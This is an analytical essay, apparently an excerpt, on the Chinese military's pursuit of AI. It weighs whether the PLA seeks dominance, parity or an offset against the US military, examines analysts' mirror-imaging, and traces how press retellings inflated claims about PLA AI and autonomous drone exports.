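It is less certain how much of the lesson would apply to a war with China. The White House's list of Iranian targets included 1,450 connected with industry, such as factories, which stay in one place, while Chinese warships and mobile missile launchers can move. China could also do far more than Iran to disrupt the satellites and data links that Maven relies on. FPRI (2025) warned that such disruption could leave PLA commanders without reliable AI, and the same danger applies to American commanders, who have grown used to having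 it. Ma notes that, according to CSIS, the US military has no recent experience of fighting a major power either.

The PLA is trying to learn from other countries' wars. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how Chinese analysts identify innovations in the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, and how the PLA turns these into training, purchases and new units. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026) describes this effort as the most systematic of any outside power, but limited because China isn't fighting the war. Although the PLA can learn which drones survive jamming by watching, it can't learn that way how its own officers will react when their screens go blank.

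The value of combat experience also depends on the task. Engineers can test a ship's missile-detection software in peacetime by flying target drones at the ship hundreds of times, including in bad weather and with jamming. If the PLA did this honestly, its lack of combat experience would matter little for that system. Nobody can test software that runs a whole campaign this way, because the main difficulty is an enemy trying to win, and developers would learn more about that from a few weeks of war than from years of exercises.

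Noon and Bassler (2021), in *Schrodinger's Military?*, compared the PLA to Schrödinger's cat, which counts as both alive and dead until somebody opens the box. They suggested that only real combat might reveal how far the PLA has come. Until then, its lack of combat experience is mainly a reason to be less certain about its AI. It is also a reason to expect somewhat worse performance, since most systems do worse in war than in tests, but how much worse is unknown and would differ between systems. In a long war, this shortfall would shrink as the PLA gained experience.

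## Does the PLA seek dominance, parity or an offset?

Whether the PLA's AI is good enough depends partly on what the PLA wants it for. A force that only has to keep American ships away from Taiwan can settle for much less than one that wants to be the strongest in the world. Western analysts ascribe three aims to the PLA:

- Dominance means being clearly superior to the US military.
- Parity means being roughly its equal.
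- An offset means canceling particular American advantages without matching the whole force. CSIS's *The Next Offset* defines it as an effort to counter an adversary's advantages affordably, by combining technology with new operational concepts.

The word "offset" causes confusion because the Pentagon has used it for a more ambitious goal. Its Third Offset strategy of the mid-2010s relied on AI, robotics and related technologies to give the US military a new edge over its rivals, a goal closer to dominance. A military that achieves an offset in the narrower sense may still be weaker overall.

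### What each aim would predict

If the PLA had only one of these aims, its behavior should show it in three areas.

| Aim | What it would buy | How it would plan to fight | Which limits it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | AI of every kind, including kinds the US lacks, with no obvious stopping point | In new ways that make American experience less valuable | Few, especially where it expects to lead |
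| Parity | Equivalents of American systems, soon after the originals | Much as the leading militaries do | Those that bind both sides equally |
| Offset | AI aimed at what US forces depend on, such as satellites, networks and carriers | By striking weak points early | Those that restrict American strengths but leave its own countermeasures alone |

These are tendencies that a clever government could depart from, and they are hard to apply to China's record on arms limits. In December 2016, China submitted a paper to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons, calling for international law to regulate fully autonomous weapons. Kania found this encouraging but doubted that it would restrain the PLA, which has often treated international law as a tool to use against others. The proposal could fit parity or an offset if China meant it, or dominance if China hoped to slow the United States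 while continuing its own work.

### Dominance: overtaking on a bend

In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania made an early and influential case that the PLA seeks dominance, writing that it was attempting to "overtake, rather than just catch up with or match" American progress in military AI. Much of her case rests on statements by senior officers. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Using a Chinese phrase, he compared AI to a bend in the road where a slower car can overtake a faster one. He thought AI would change military units, equipment and operations so deeply that older advantages would count for less.

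The United States built its military lead on information technology, precision weapons and stealth, and the PLA came late to all of them. Kania argued that the United States had no decisive lead in AI and might never get one. The metaphor means that if AI decides future wars, China could overtake the US military without first catching up in everything else.

PLA strategists came to believe that AI might be this important in large part because of a Go match. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the PLA responded with high-level seminars. Influential strategists took the result as proof that AI could handle the complex planning that war requires. Some expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, when combat would become too fast for human minds to follow. In September 2017 an AI system beat human teams by 7 to 1 in a war-gaming contest at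 the PLA's National Defense University. A war game is far simpler than a war, but the idea appealed to the PLA because the Americans' long combat experience would be worth less if software could make better decisions than commanders.

Kania still held this view in 2021. In a journal article on the PLA's strategic thinking, she argued that the PLA wanted to equal the US military and then overtake it by seizing the initiative in a worldwide revolution in military affairs. She expected the PLA's methods to differ from American ones because its culture, organization and needs were different. She acknowledged that some Chinese military writers were more skeptical and that people within the PLA probably disagreed.

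These sources are good evidence that senior people hoped to overtake the United States, but weaker evidence of a plan. General Liu's commission guided the development of military technology, so he had a professional reason to describe it as revolutionary. In remarks Kania quoted in 2017, Xi urged the PLA to "seize the high ground", which suggests dominance, but also to close the gap with the United States as fast as possible, which parity would require too. Kania wrote that the PLA did not appear to have a formal AI strategy, and that technical officers and commanders probably saw the matter differently.

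In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon writes that China wants "to displace the United States" as the strongest country in the world, and that the PLA is central to this effort. This national ambition does not necessarily mean that the PLA seeks dominance, because China could conceivably achieve it through trade, industry and diplomacy, with armed forces only as good as America's.

The department's account of the 2027 goals is more useful because it gives different goals for different opponents. Against Taiwan, the PLA must be able to win a "strategic decisive victory". Against other countries in the region, it seeks "strategic deterrence and control". Against the United States, it seeks "strategic counterbalance" in nuclear weapons and other strategic fields. "Counterbalance" fits parity or an offset much better than dominance, though this goal covers only 2027, not 2049.

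### Parity: a place among the best

The argument for parity centers on the meaning of "world-class", the PLA's goal for 2049. Fravel (2020), in *China's "World-Class Military" Ambitions*, points out that the Chinese term means first-rate or top-tier, so a world-class military belongs to an elite group but need not be the best in it. Xi used the same term in his 2017 speech for the universities, companies, scientists and manufacturing clusters he wanted China to have, where it does not imply that only China would have good ones.

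Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, also read Chinese commentaries on the phrase. A professor at the PLA's National Defense University wrote of having the strength to "match" the militaries of world powers, and one at the Academy of Military Science wrote of being able to compete with world-class rivals. Some commentators listed Russia as a world-class military alongside the United States, and a few added France and Britain. This is strong evidence for Fravel's reading, because Russia, France and Britain could not be on the list if "world-class" meant supreme.

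AI has only a modest place in these discussions. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Fravel (2019) quoted a long list of standards for a world-class military from Xiao Tiefeng of the Academy of Military Science. They include near-real-time intelligence, the ability to send forces to other continents, good regulations and a good international image. Xiao mentions intelligentization once, as part of having modern equipment. By these standards, the PLA could lead the world in military AI and still not be world-class.

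US Secretary of Defense Mark Esper read the goal very differently. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2020, he said that China intended "to dominate Asia as the preeminent global military power" by 2049. Fravel found no such goal in the Chinese texts, but his evidence has limits. The commentators mostly wrote in a personal capacity, and the Chinese government had never defined "world-class", which its 2019 defense white paper used twice without explanation.

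A more serious challenge came in August 2025, when *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, published a defense academic's explanation of the goal. Liu's *People's Daily spells out PLA's mid-century goal* reports the academic's view that the PLA must measure itself against the world's strongest military, clearly meaning the US military, as it tries to beat the global competition. The Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Declares World-Class Ambitions with 'Strongest Army' Benchmark* adds that the academic claimed the PLA's values were superior to those of Western militaries.

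The *People's Daily* article counts against Fravel's reading more than Esper's speech did because it comes from the party's own newspaper. A military can measure itself against the strongest one and still seek only parity, but the talk of beating the competition goes further. Fravel may have been right about how Chinese writers used the phrase between 2016 and 2019, and the party may have raised its ambitions since. One academic's article isn't enough to settle that.

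Frohman and Rausch write in the introduction to *The PLA's Long March toward a World-Class Military*, a 2025 book from the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research institute, that China wants the PLA to match the US armed forces in combat capability. They write that China also wants the PLA to help the country catch up with the United States and eventually surpass it. Military parity would then be a means to national dominance, and the Pentagon's sentence about displacing the United States would be compatible with Fravel's definition.

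Evan McKinney, a retired US Air Force officer who wrote the book's first chapter, doubts that China would stop at parity. He considers the American and Chinese militaries the only two that already deserve to be called world-class, and argues that the PLA's goals for 2027 and 2035 would require a world-class force long before 2049. He concludes that the mid-century goal must involve something larger, including influence over international rules and opinion, and advises US policymakers to plan for a PLA "at or beyond a U.S. standard". His argument depends on the PLA rating itself as highly as he does, but the 2019 white paper said that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". A force that considers itself that far behind could sensibly allow 30 years just to catch up.

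The PLA's research habits also suggest that it seeks parity, because it seems to follow the American lead. Kania observed in Foreign Affairs (2017) that the PLA was pursuing many of the technologies the US military had prioritized. Its researchers had followed the Third Offset closely, and it feared a "technological surprise attack" if it fell behind. Major General Hu Xiaofeng, a leading figure in Chinese war-gaming, studied Deep Green, an American research program on decision aids for commanders.

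The Deep Green example also complicates Kania's case for dominance. She thought the PLA might concentrate on AI for command decisions while the US military worked on more immediate, tactical uses. If part of that Chinese effort began as a study of an American program, it was less original than it looked. But the PLA could copy the US military and still want to overtake it, since companies and armies have often begun by imitating a rival they later beat.

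### Offset: canceling American advantages

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, was one of the main architects of the Third Offset. In CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019), he and Greg Grant argue that China has been carrying out an offset strategy of its own. During the Cold War, the United States used technology to make up for the Soviet Union's larger army, first with small nuclear weapons and later with precision conventional weapons guided by long-range sensors. China instead needed to make up for American technology.

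Work and Grant trace the strategy's urgency partly to 1996, when China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. The PLA could not even track the carriers, they write, let alone stop them. Between then and 2015, Chinese defense spending rose by at least 620 percent after inflation. From what the money bought, they identify five lines of effort:

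- using industrial espionage and military-civil fusion to acquire technology comparable to America's
- crippling the networks that connect American sensors, commanders and weapons, which the PLA calls "systems destruction warfare"
- building enough long-range, precise missiles to strike effectively at the start of a war
- keeping some weapons secret until a war begins
- becoming the world leader in AI, then using it for military superiority

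Work described the reasoning behind the PLA's missiles in *China's Competitive Strategy* (Strategic Studies Quarterly, 2019). The PLA tries to build weapons that outrange American ones, so that it can concentrate fire on part of the US force before the Americans can shoot back. It could gain this advantage without a better military overall.

PLA interest in AI fits this account. Under its core operational concept, the PLA would use AI to find weak points in the American system, and its procurement requests include tools for detecting submarines and tracking satellites. Kania suggested that the PLA might use swarms of drones to overwhelm a carrier's defenses. She also found PLA funding for software that recognizes targets automatically, and thought the PLA would probably pursue electronic warfare systems that learn how to counter an enemy's signals. American forces in the western Pacific depend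 heavily on satellites, data links and carriers because they operate so far from home. The PLA's choice of targets shows that it is preparing to fight the United States, but not necessarily that it seeks an offset, since every modern military wants to find its enemy's ships and jam its radios.

Work and Grant concede that Chinese strategists do not describe their aims as an offset. In Defense & Aerospace Report's *CNAS’ Work on China’s Strategy to Offset US Military Advantages* (2018), Work said he inferred the strategy from Chinese investments, training and new units: "You can kind of see it." The Diplomat's *Is China Pulling Off Its Own ’Offset’ Strategy?* (2019) notes that Work and Grant also recast the Third Offset as a way to disrupt the Chinese one. Work had spent years designing an American offset, which might have made him better at recognizing one abroad or more likely to see one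 that wasn't there.

Fravel and Twomey (2015) raised a similar problem with an older American label, "counter-intervention", meaning a strategy to keep US forces out of a regional war. They found that Chinese writers rarely if ever mentioned the concept. They questioned the supposed strategy but accepted that China was deploying missiles and submarines that could deny nearby seas to an enemy. Kania took much the same position on offsets in 2021, writing that the PLA did not use the word for what it was doing but that an offset could be the effect in practice.

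### A hard case: finding an aircraft carrier

AI that finds ships at sea would help the PLA whether it seeks dominance, parity or an offset. The PLA has had reason to want it since 1996, when the United States sent two carrier groups to the waters near Taiwan. China has since fielded the DF-21D, a missile that can maneuver toward a moving ship in the last part of its flight. The missile still has to arrive in roughly the right place, so the PLA has to find the ship first. Satellites can collect more images than people can quickly examine, and software that picks out the carrier could save time.

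The PLA could publish the same request for proposal whether it sought dominance, parity or an offset. A supporter of the dominance reading could say that the PLA wants to find ships faster than any other military can. On the parity reading, it wants an ability the US Navy already has. On the offset reading, it wants to make carriers too vulnerable to use near Taiwan, which would take away one of America's main ways of bringing air power to a distant war.

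The aims begin to differ once the software works well enough, because an offset needs it to improve only up to a point. The Department of War estimates that PLA strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from China, and finding a carrier beyond that range would be much less useful. A half-circle with a radius of 2,000 nautical miles, drawn out to sea from one point on the Chinese coast, has an area equal to about 6 percent of the world's oceans. The list of essential targets is also short, since the US Navy has about a dozen large carriers. The software could provide an offset without being better than its American counterpart, as long as it directed missiles close enough to those ships, often enough that an American admiral kept them away.

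If the PLA sought parity, it would want to know how quickly the US military can find a Chinese destroyer in bad weather, and would keep working until it could find an American one about as quickly. Dominance would require more than parity or an offset. The PLA would have to find American ships better than the Americans could find Chinese ones, hide its own fleet, and keep improving even after it could threaten US carriers near Taiwan.

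Satellite coverage can mislead analysts who are trying to tell these aims apart. Satellites in low orbit circle the whole planet, so a group that China launched to watch the Philippine Sea would also pass over much of the Atlantic. An analyst might then infer a worldwide ambition from coverage that the orbits alone explain. How the PLA uses the images is a better clue, though outsiders seldom have this information. If it processes pictures of the western Pacific within minutes and leaves the rest for days, it probably has a regional purpose.

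China's response to a proposed limit on military AI would not clearly show which aim the PLA has, either. If the United States proposed a ban on using AI to choose ships as targets, a PLA seeking an offset would refuse because it would lose its main way to counter American carriers. A PLA seeking dominance would probably refuse too. Only a PLA seeking parity might agree, and even it could reasonably object that the ban would help the side with more carriers.

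### Stages, regions and services

Work and Grant treat the three aims as stages of one strategy, in which an offset is a means to eventual dominance. Strategic Studies Quarterly summarizes Work's version as a strategy to overcome technological inferiority, reach parity and then achieve superiority. While the PLA was weaker, it looked for ways to defeat a more advanced enemy. Rough parity in guided weapons and networks would improve its chances of deterring the United States from intervening near China. Superiority would let it push American forces out to the second island chain, which runs from Japan through Guam, and perhaps farther. CNAS (2019) describes the short-term goal as making intervention in the western Pacific too damaging for Washington, and the eventual goal as becoming the world's premier military force.

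Work and Grant's account may be too flexible to test, because evidence for any one of the aims can be read as evidence for a stage in their sequence. Their case would be stronger if they had specified what the PLA should stop doing as it moves from one stage to the next. Tirk describes a less orderly process in which the PLA buys traditional and asymmetric weapons at the same time. Both kinds serve several goals, including taking Taiwan despite American intervention and becoming world-class by 2049, which suggests that the aims overlap.

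The PLA's aims may also differ by region. Fravel expects it to concentrate on East Asia as long as China's major territorial disputes, especially over Taiwan, remain unresolved. He thinks China has focused on reducing America's ability to play a decisive part in those disputes, which resembles an offset, rather than on expelling America from the region. But he also warns that the PLA could become the dominant military in East Asia. Much of his disagreement with Esper is therefore about the rest of the world.

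Overseas bases give some support to Fravel's side. He counted American military facilities in roughly 40 countries. McKinney counts two Chinese ones, in Djibouti and at Ream in Cambodia, and finds no evidence in Chinese writing that the PLA plans a network like America's. This is fairly good evidence against a Chinese plan for global military dominance on the American model, but much weaker evidence about its aims in AI, because a country can lead in software without foreign bases.

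The services also seem to differ. In Frohman and Rausch's book, Christopher Sharman and Andrew Erickson use the PLA Navy's internal speeches and documents to show that it seeks dominance, aiming to be "more powerful than the world's most powerful navy". Joshua Arostegui and Jake Vartanian find that the PLA's ground force combines parity with an offset. It wants to match the US Army in key areas and gain advantages elsewhere to compensate for where it trails. Gerald Brown describes China's nuclear forces as a means of "counterbalancing and controlling" the United States. None of these findings is specifically about AI, but they suggest that two services could want the same algorithm for different reasons. For example, the navy might want ship-finding software to help it dominate the sea, while the rocket force might want it only for targeting.

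The analysts also disagree partly because they prefer different kinds of evidence. Kania relied heavily on speeches and strategic writing, in which officers describe what they hope for. Fravel studied the meaning of an official phrase, which has to suit the whole force. Work looked at weapons, many of which the PLA had bought with American ships and bases in mind.

The evidence best supports an offset as the PLA's aim for the next few years. The PLA's concepts and many of its purchases point to an offset, and its stated 2027 goal is consistent with one. There is also good evidence that some senior officers hope to overtake the United States through AI, but no public Chinese document sets this as a target with a date and a measure. Parity is a plausible reading of the PLA's general goal for 2049, but it is the least informative about AI.

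### Evidence that could separate the aims

The most revealing evidence would be what the PLA did once it could reliably find and hit carriers near Taiwan. If it then moved money and engineers from ship-finding AI to other problems, that would suggest it had wanted an offset. If it kept extending the system to distant oceans where it had no dispute, dominance would become more likely. But other countries might not learn of the success for years, and the PLA could keep spending only because the Americans had found better ways to hide their carriers.

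The order in which programs appear could also help analysts judge which goal the PLA is pursuing. A PLA seeking parity should usually start a program after the US military has started a similar one. If it repeatedly fielded useful kinds of AI that had no American equivalent, the case that it seeks parity would weaken. Analysts would need to know when each program began, which is difficult when either may be secret.

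American failures might be even more informative than American successes. If the Pentagon abandoned a type of AI after disappointing tests, a PLA that was mainly following the United States would probably lose interest too, while one with its own theory of future war would be more likely to continue.

The PLA's attitude to human control is a less reliable sign of its aims than it may seem. Robert Work once predicted that authoritarian governments would drift toward complete automation because they see people as the weak point in a machine. Elsa Kania thought the PLA might be more willing than the US military to remove humans from decisions if this gave it an edge. But she also found Chinese writers who stressed cooperation between people and machines, and senior commanders who liked to control everything themselves. A general might reject full automation because he wants only parity, or because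 he doesn't want a computer to give orders in his place.

Internal planning documents would be the best evidence, especially any that specified how well a system had to perform and against whom. The navy's speeches show that outsiders sometimes obtain such material. A requirement to find a carrier within 1,500 nautical miles of the coast in ten minutes, for example, would suggest an offset, while a requirement to find one faster than the US Navy can find China's would suggest dominance.

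## Mirror-imaging and mistaking plans for capabilities

Foreign analysts rarely see the PLA's planning documents, and many rely instead on what they know about their own armed forces. Heuer (1999) called this habit mirror-imaging in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book drawn from articles he wrote for the CIA between 1978 and 1986. He defined it as filling gaps in one's own knowledge by assuming that the other side will probably act as the United States would in similar circumstances.

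One of Heuer's examples is from 1977, when US intelligence had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, tended to dismiss the evidence because South Africa had no enemy on whom it could effectively use a bomb. They were judging South Africa's interests as an American would. Heuer accepted that analysts with no insight into the other side's thinking may have to rely on mirror-imaging, but warned against putting much confidence in the result. Defense News' *A Chinese Way of War* (2016) similarly warned that people who unconsciously assume China's leaders share American values and beliefs may misjudge their intentions.

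Mirror-imaging occurs when an analyst lacks evidence about one military and substitutes evidence about the other. Comparing the two is not mirror-imaging if the analyst has evidence about both, such as how long each takes to find a moving ship. A simple check is to remove the evidence about the U.S. military and see whether anything left supports the claim about the PLA.

The second error is to treat a plan, an article or a prototype as a capability that ordinary units already have. CSET warns that high-level strategic plans are "poor indicators of AI development in practice". The gap between a plan and a capability can last for years. In 2011 the PLA's official dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. Nine years later, *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) found no direct evidence that the PLA had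 formally fielded a weapon that fully fitted the term, although some of its converted tanks and aircraft came close.

An analyst can easily make both errors at once by reading a Chinese plan, picturing the American system it resembles, and assuming the PLA already has that system.

### What Americans have assumed about PLA AI

The clearest case of mirror-imaging concerns Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's effort to link troops, sensors and databases across land, air, sea, space and cyberspace. When the Pentagon described the PLA's multi-domain precision warfare in November 2022, some American writers took it for the same thing. The military website Warrior Maven ran the headline *China's New Multi-Domain Precision Warfare Operational Concept Completely Mirrors US Strategy*. Another Warrior Maven article, which shows the reasoning behind such claims, conceded that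 the state of China's AI-enabled information sharing "may not be known" but called it "a reasonable assumption" that China was emphasizing this kind of network. The assumption may well be right, but it seems reasonable mostly because of American experience.

Michael Dahm, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, had already questioned the idea behind it in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He wrote that Americans tend to focus on how AI can help forces carry out lethal attacks, while Chinese strategists mainly want it for controlling information. In his account, the PLA would first try to crash the enemy's information networks, using physical attacks and other means. It would then use long-range weapons to destroy units that could no longer work together. If the first step succeeded, the PLA might not need to destroy much of the enemy force. Kim (2026),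 in *Multi-Domain Operations in System-Centric Warfare*, traces this thinking to the early 1990s, long before JADC2.

An American planner who expects a Chinese JADC2 will worry mostly about how fast the PLA can shoot, and may neglect the networks that the PLA wants to attack first. But Dahm relied mainly on articles in official Chinese media, which are evidence of what PLA writers wanted in 2019 and 2020, not of what the PLA had. The contrast with the US military is also one of emphasis, because the PLA has since asked for plenty of target-recognition software and the US military jams and hacks networks too.

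Americans have also made assumptions about when the PLA would let machines decide to kill. The National Interest's *Would Russia Or China Unleash AI Weapons Without Human Control* describes a longstanding concern among Pentagon leaders that China and Russia will not follow ethical guidelines like those of the United States. This concern involves some mirror-imaging, even though it seems to assume that China is different. In American debates, ethics is a main reason for keeping a human in control, so a government with fewer scruples appears to have no reason to do so. In an early article, *The Next U.S.-China Arms Race*, Kania gave the concern some support by observing that worries about keeping a human "in the loop" seemed less common in PLA writing, though she thought it too early to predict what the PLA would do.

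In 2024, Bresnick wrote that, "contrary to some U.S. discussions", many of the Chinese experts he studied had misgivings about using AI that they could not trust. They mentioned civilian deaths, but they also worried that such systems would attack their own side, start or widen a war, or fight badly. Even a commander with no ethical objection to autonomous weapons could therefore refuse one that might attack his own forces.

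The PLA may also have different reasons for using such systems. Noon and Bassler found Chinese theorists hoping that algorithms would let a few generals direct swarms of machines from a safe distance behind the front. The US military favors "mission command", in which a senior officer sets the goal and juniors decide how to reach it. The same software could therefore shift decisions to senior officers in the PLA and to junior officers in the US military.

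Chinese terms cause trouble of their own. In April 2018 the Chinese delegation to a United Nations meeting said it wanted to ban the use of "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". Under the Pentagon's definition, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once somebody activates it, so a ban on using such weapons would have been a large concession. But Kania pointed out that the Chinese definition covered only weapons with five characteristics:

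- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill indiscriminately.
- They learn by themselves, in ways that exceed human expectations.

If a drone searches an area, picks out a radar and destroys it unaided, but its operator can call it off at any time, it is autonomous by the Pentagon's definition but not by China's. Kania noted that no military seems to want a weapon that nobody can stop, so China would have given up almost nothing under the proposed ban.

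### The United States as China's benchmark

Some of the resemblance between Chinese and American military AI is real. For *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, researchers at Lancaster University in England collected 140 Chinese articles, published between 1988 and 2022, whose titles contained the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military". Most of the writers worked for Chinese military institutes, universities or companies. Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, and its name appeared more often than the names of all other countries combined.

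The researchers conclude that Chinese strategists use the United States as a benchmark for China's progress and a model to imitate. The earliest article, from 1988, urged China to start studying a type of decision support system that was developing quickly in the United States. Interest stayed low until 2015, when it grew following the Pentagon's announcement of its Third Offset strategy in late 2014. It grew further in 2016, when AlphaGo won at Go and the White House published two reports on AI. The most cited of the 140 articles is about AlphaGo and its military potential. Its co-author Hu Xiaofeng, a PLA war-gaming expert, wrote elsewhere that a military could catch up gradually in machinery and networks, but that in AI, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up."

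The Lancaster researchers find that Chinese writers talk more about catching up with the United States than about overtaking it. Some even thought China was behind Israel and Russia in practical uses of AI. These findings fit the view that the PLA aims for parity better than senior officers' speeches do. But the articles do not represent the PLA's official position, and people who put "intelligent" and "military" in a title tend to be enthusiasts. The word counts also measure attention to the United States, not imitation of it. The Pentagon publishes far more about its plans than most militaries, so Chinese authors would have reason to cite it often even if they meant to do something else.

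Other researchers have noticed the borrowing. Dahm found that PLA authors are fond of the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), an American model of how a fighter makes decisions. A commentary from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that intelligentized warfare "is not a new concept" and overlaps in many respects with earlier American ideas.

### Telling copying from projection

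The best evidence of copying is a Chinese text that names its American source. Hu, for example, wrote that the American program Deep Green had inspired him. An analyst whose only evidence is a description of the American program, as in Warrior Maven's "reasonable assumption", is probably projecting.

A Chinese idea that is older than its American counterpart isn't a copy of it, but a later one isn't necessarily a copy either, because both militaries may have responded to the same problem. For example, any navy that wants to hit distant ships has to connect its sensors to its missiles, with or without JADC2 as a model.

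China's national AI plan of July 2017 came out the year after the White House reports, and according to the Lancaster study, foreign analysts found similarities ranging from broad objectives to particular recommendations. The shared objectives are weaker evidence of American influence than the shared details, because every government that wants a strong AI industry will promise to fund research. A long list of matching recommendations suggests that the Chinese drafters had read the American reports closely.

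Multi-domain precision warfare probably borrows something from the United States. The PLA began discussing it after the Pentagon had started work on JADC2, and both rely on linking forces across domains. But the aim of making an opponent's whole system collapse comes from the older Chinese theory that Kim describes. That theory may also owe something to the United States, because PLA strategists developed it soon after the American campaign in the Persian Gulf. They concluded that success depended on linking forces through integrated command and not only on superior aircraft and precise weapons. C4ISRNET's *China developing own version of JADC2 to counter US* (2023) reports that, according to US officials, the PLA wants its concept partly to counter JADC2, which would not require building a similar system.

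Chinese analysts also project their own ideas. Air University's *Chinese Views of All-Domain Operations* (2020) cites a 2017 Chinese newspaper article in which an expert said the US Army's concept of multi-domain battle was nothing new and had not surpassed "unrestricted warfare", the idea two Chinese colonels put forward in their 1999 book.

### Making the PLA too strange

An analyst who takes Heuer's warning too far can make the opposite mistake and treat Chinese officers as too foreign to act for ordinary military reasons. The National Interest's *China's New War Strategy Is More About Confusing Enemy Forces* introduces the PLA's "systems destruction warfare" with a quotation from Sun Tzu, who wrote about 2,500 years ago that the best kind of war is one won without fighting. The full headline contrasts confusing the enemy with missile strikes. Yet in Dahm's account the PLA would physically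 attack networks and then use long-range weapons against what was left, so it would probably still rely heavily on missiles.

The PLA's strategy also has a simpler explanation than ancient philosophy, which is that US forces near Taiwan would depend on satellites and data links, and an officer from almost any country would think of attacking them. Chinese officers have read many of the same books as their Western counterparts. An opinion article in Taiwan News reports that Chinese materials for teaching strategy include eight translated Western works, among them works by Clausewitz and Liddell Hart and a West Point text on military strategy.

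Inverse's *The Pentagon Is Worried About Killer Robots From China and Russia* reports Robert Work's prediction that authoritarian governments would favor automation. This prediction carries a similar risk. He may be right, but the PLA also complains that many of its officers struggle to make decisions, and a democracy with the same problem might want the same software.

Some differences are real. Dahm thinks the PLA's Marxist-Leninist heritage encourages it to treat war as a scientific process whose outcomes planners can calculate. This may make Chinese officers more hopeful than American ones that AI can design a campaign in advance, though American planners have sometimes had similar hopes.

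### From "will likely" to "first tested"

The Pentagon's November 2022 report on China contained two modest statements that journalists strengthened in retelling. One was that the PLA had begun discussing multi-domain precision warfare in 2021. The other, in a passage about informatized war, was that the PLA's future information systems "will likely implement" AI and other new technologies. The Pentagon wrote that the PLA had already begun doing this, but gave big data analytics as its example.

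In January 2023 a C4ISRNET reporter wrote that JADC2 "leans on" AI to sift through data and inform decisions, and that China's concept and its other approaches to conflict "do, too". This turned the Pentagon's forecast about future systems into a claim about the present and about a particular concept. The Pentagon's original sentence appeared directly below, so a careful reader could have noticed the change.

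A week later the *South China Morning Post* retold the C4ISRNET story. Liu, crediting the Pentagon's report, wrote that the PLA "first tested" the concept in 2021. The change from "teased" to "tested" may have been accidental, but it matters because testing the concept, unlike discussing it, would require units, networks and software that could work together. An analyst who trusted the article could conclude that the PLA had possessed all of these for more than a year.

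Shephard Media's *China's multi-domain warfare concept could outpace US JADC2, warns ex-general* expanded the concept further, though the article itself calls a network that can cripple an enemy's systems China's "aspirational end-state". The former general was by then a senior vice president for multi-domain solutions at Cubic, a defense supplier.

Another retelling can be traced to a Chinese source, although it concerned a product for export, not a PLA system. The Chinese company Ziyan marketed the Blowfish, a small armed helicopter drone, as highly autonomous. On November 5, 2019, US Secretary of Defense Mark Esper told an NSCAI conference that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including lethal strikes. He didn't name a drone, but Kania thought he may have had one of Ziyan's in mind. Breaking Defense (2019) noted that he clearly stressed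 the word "advertised".

Other journalists soon dropped the word:

- Inside Defense's *China exporting lethal, autonomous weapons to Middle East, Esper warns* (2019) leaves it out of the headline but includes it in the first sentence.
- FlightGlobal's *DoD warns China exporting killer autonomous drones* has Esper saying that China "has already started selling" autonomous drones, then quotes what he actually said.
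- Defense One's *SecDef* (2019), whose full headline says that China is exporting killer robots, first describes drones that China "advertises" as having lethal autonomy. In the next sentence, they have become drones "capable of taking life with little or no human oversight".

By then a salesman's claim seemed to have the backing of the US Secretary of Defense, although he had not vouched for it. Nobody in this chain reported a test of the drone, and Kania observes that outsiders can't easily tell from a drone's appearance how much it does on its own rather than relying on a remote operator.

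### Errors that make the PLA look weaker

Analysts can also underestimate the PLA, often by dismissing its work as imitation. The National Interest's *China's Command and Control Strategy Looks Suspiciously Familiar* (2021) presents Chinese efforts to link forces as a copy of the Pentagon's, and discusses them alongside China's theft of American weapons technology. Even if that is true, it is little evidence of how well the copy works. A missile built from a stolen design can still sink a ship, and a military that starts second can skip the approaches that failed for the first.

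The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* is more careful. It treats DeepSeek's R1 model as a sign that China "maintains a strong capacity for innovation", but notes that China also relies on foreign partners, Western open-source technology and theft. Innovation and borrowing often go together, and the PLA can use the resulting model however it was developed.

A subtler mistake is to infer bad software from a bad political system. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) argues that the Communist Party filters intelligence, so AI trained on it could give China's leaders an inflated idea of their chances in a war over Taiwan. The worry is reasonable for software that forecasts how Taiwanese voters or American presidents will behave, because the party has firm views on both. The argument is weaker for software that recognizes submarines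 by sound, because no official has a political reason to alter recordings of propeller noise. Units might still falsify their test results, but that is a separate problem.

Noon and Bassler concluded in 2021 that Chinese theorists of intelligentized warfare rarely discussed the fragility of AI and had too much faith in it. Some even compared future war to the Star Wars films. But in 2020 Dahm had found PLA authors insisting that people remain in the dominant role, and Bresnick and Takagi later found many detailed warnings about AI. Enthusiasts far outnumber skeptics in the Lancaster study, although two Chinese writers, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that adopting AI on the basis of vague hopes could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". American planners could be wrong to expect every Chinese commander to trust his software blindly.

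Dahm also rejected the idea that the PLA has a Soviet-style command system in which units or drones would be helpless once an enemy cut them off from headquarters. PLA writers think the PLA can build instructions into plans and machines beforehand. It is uncertain whether this would work against an enemy who behaved unexpectedly, but it means jamming a radio link might not stop a Chinese drone.

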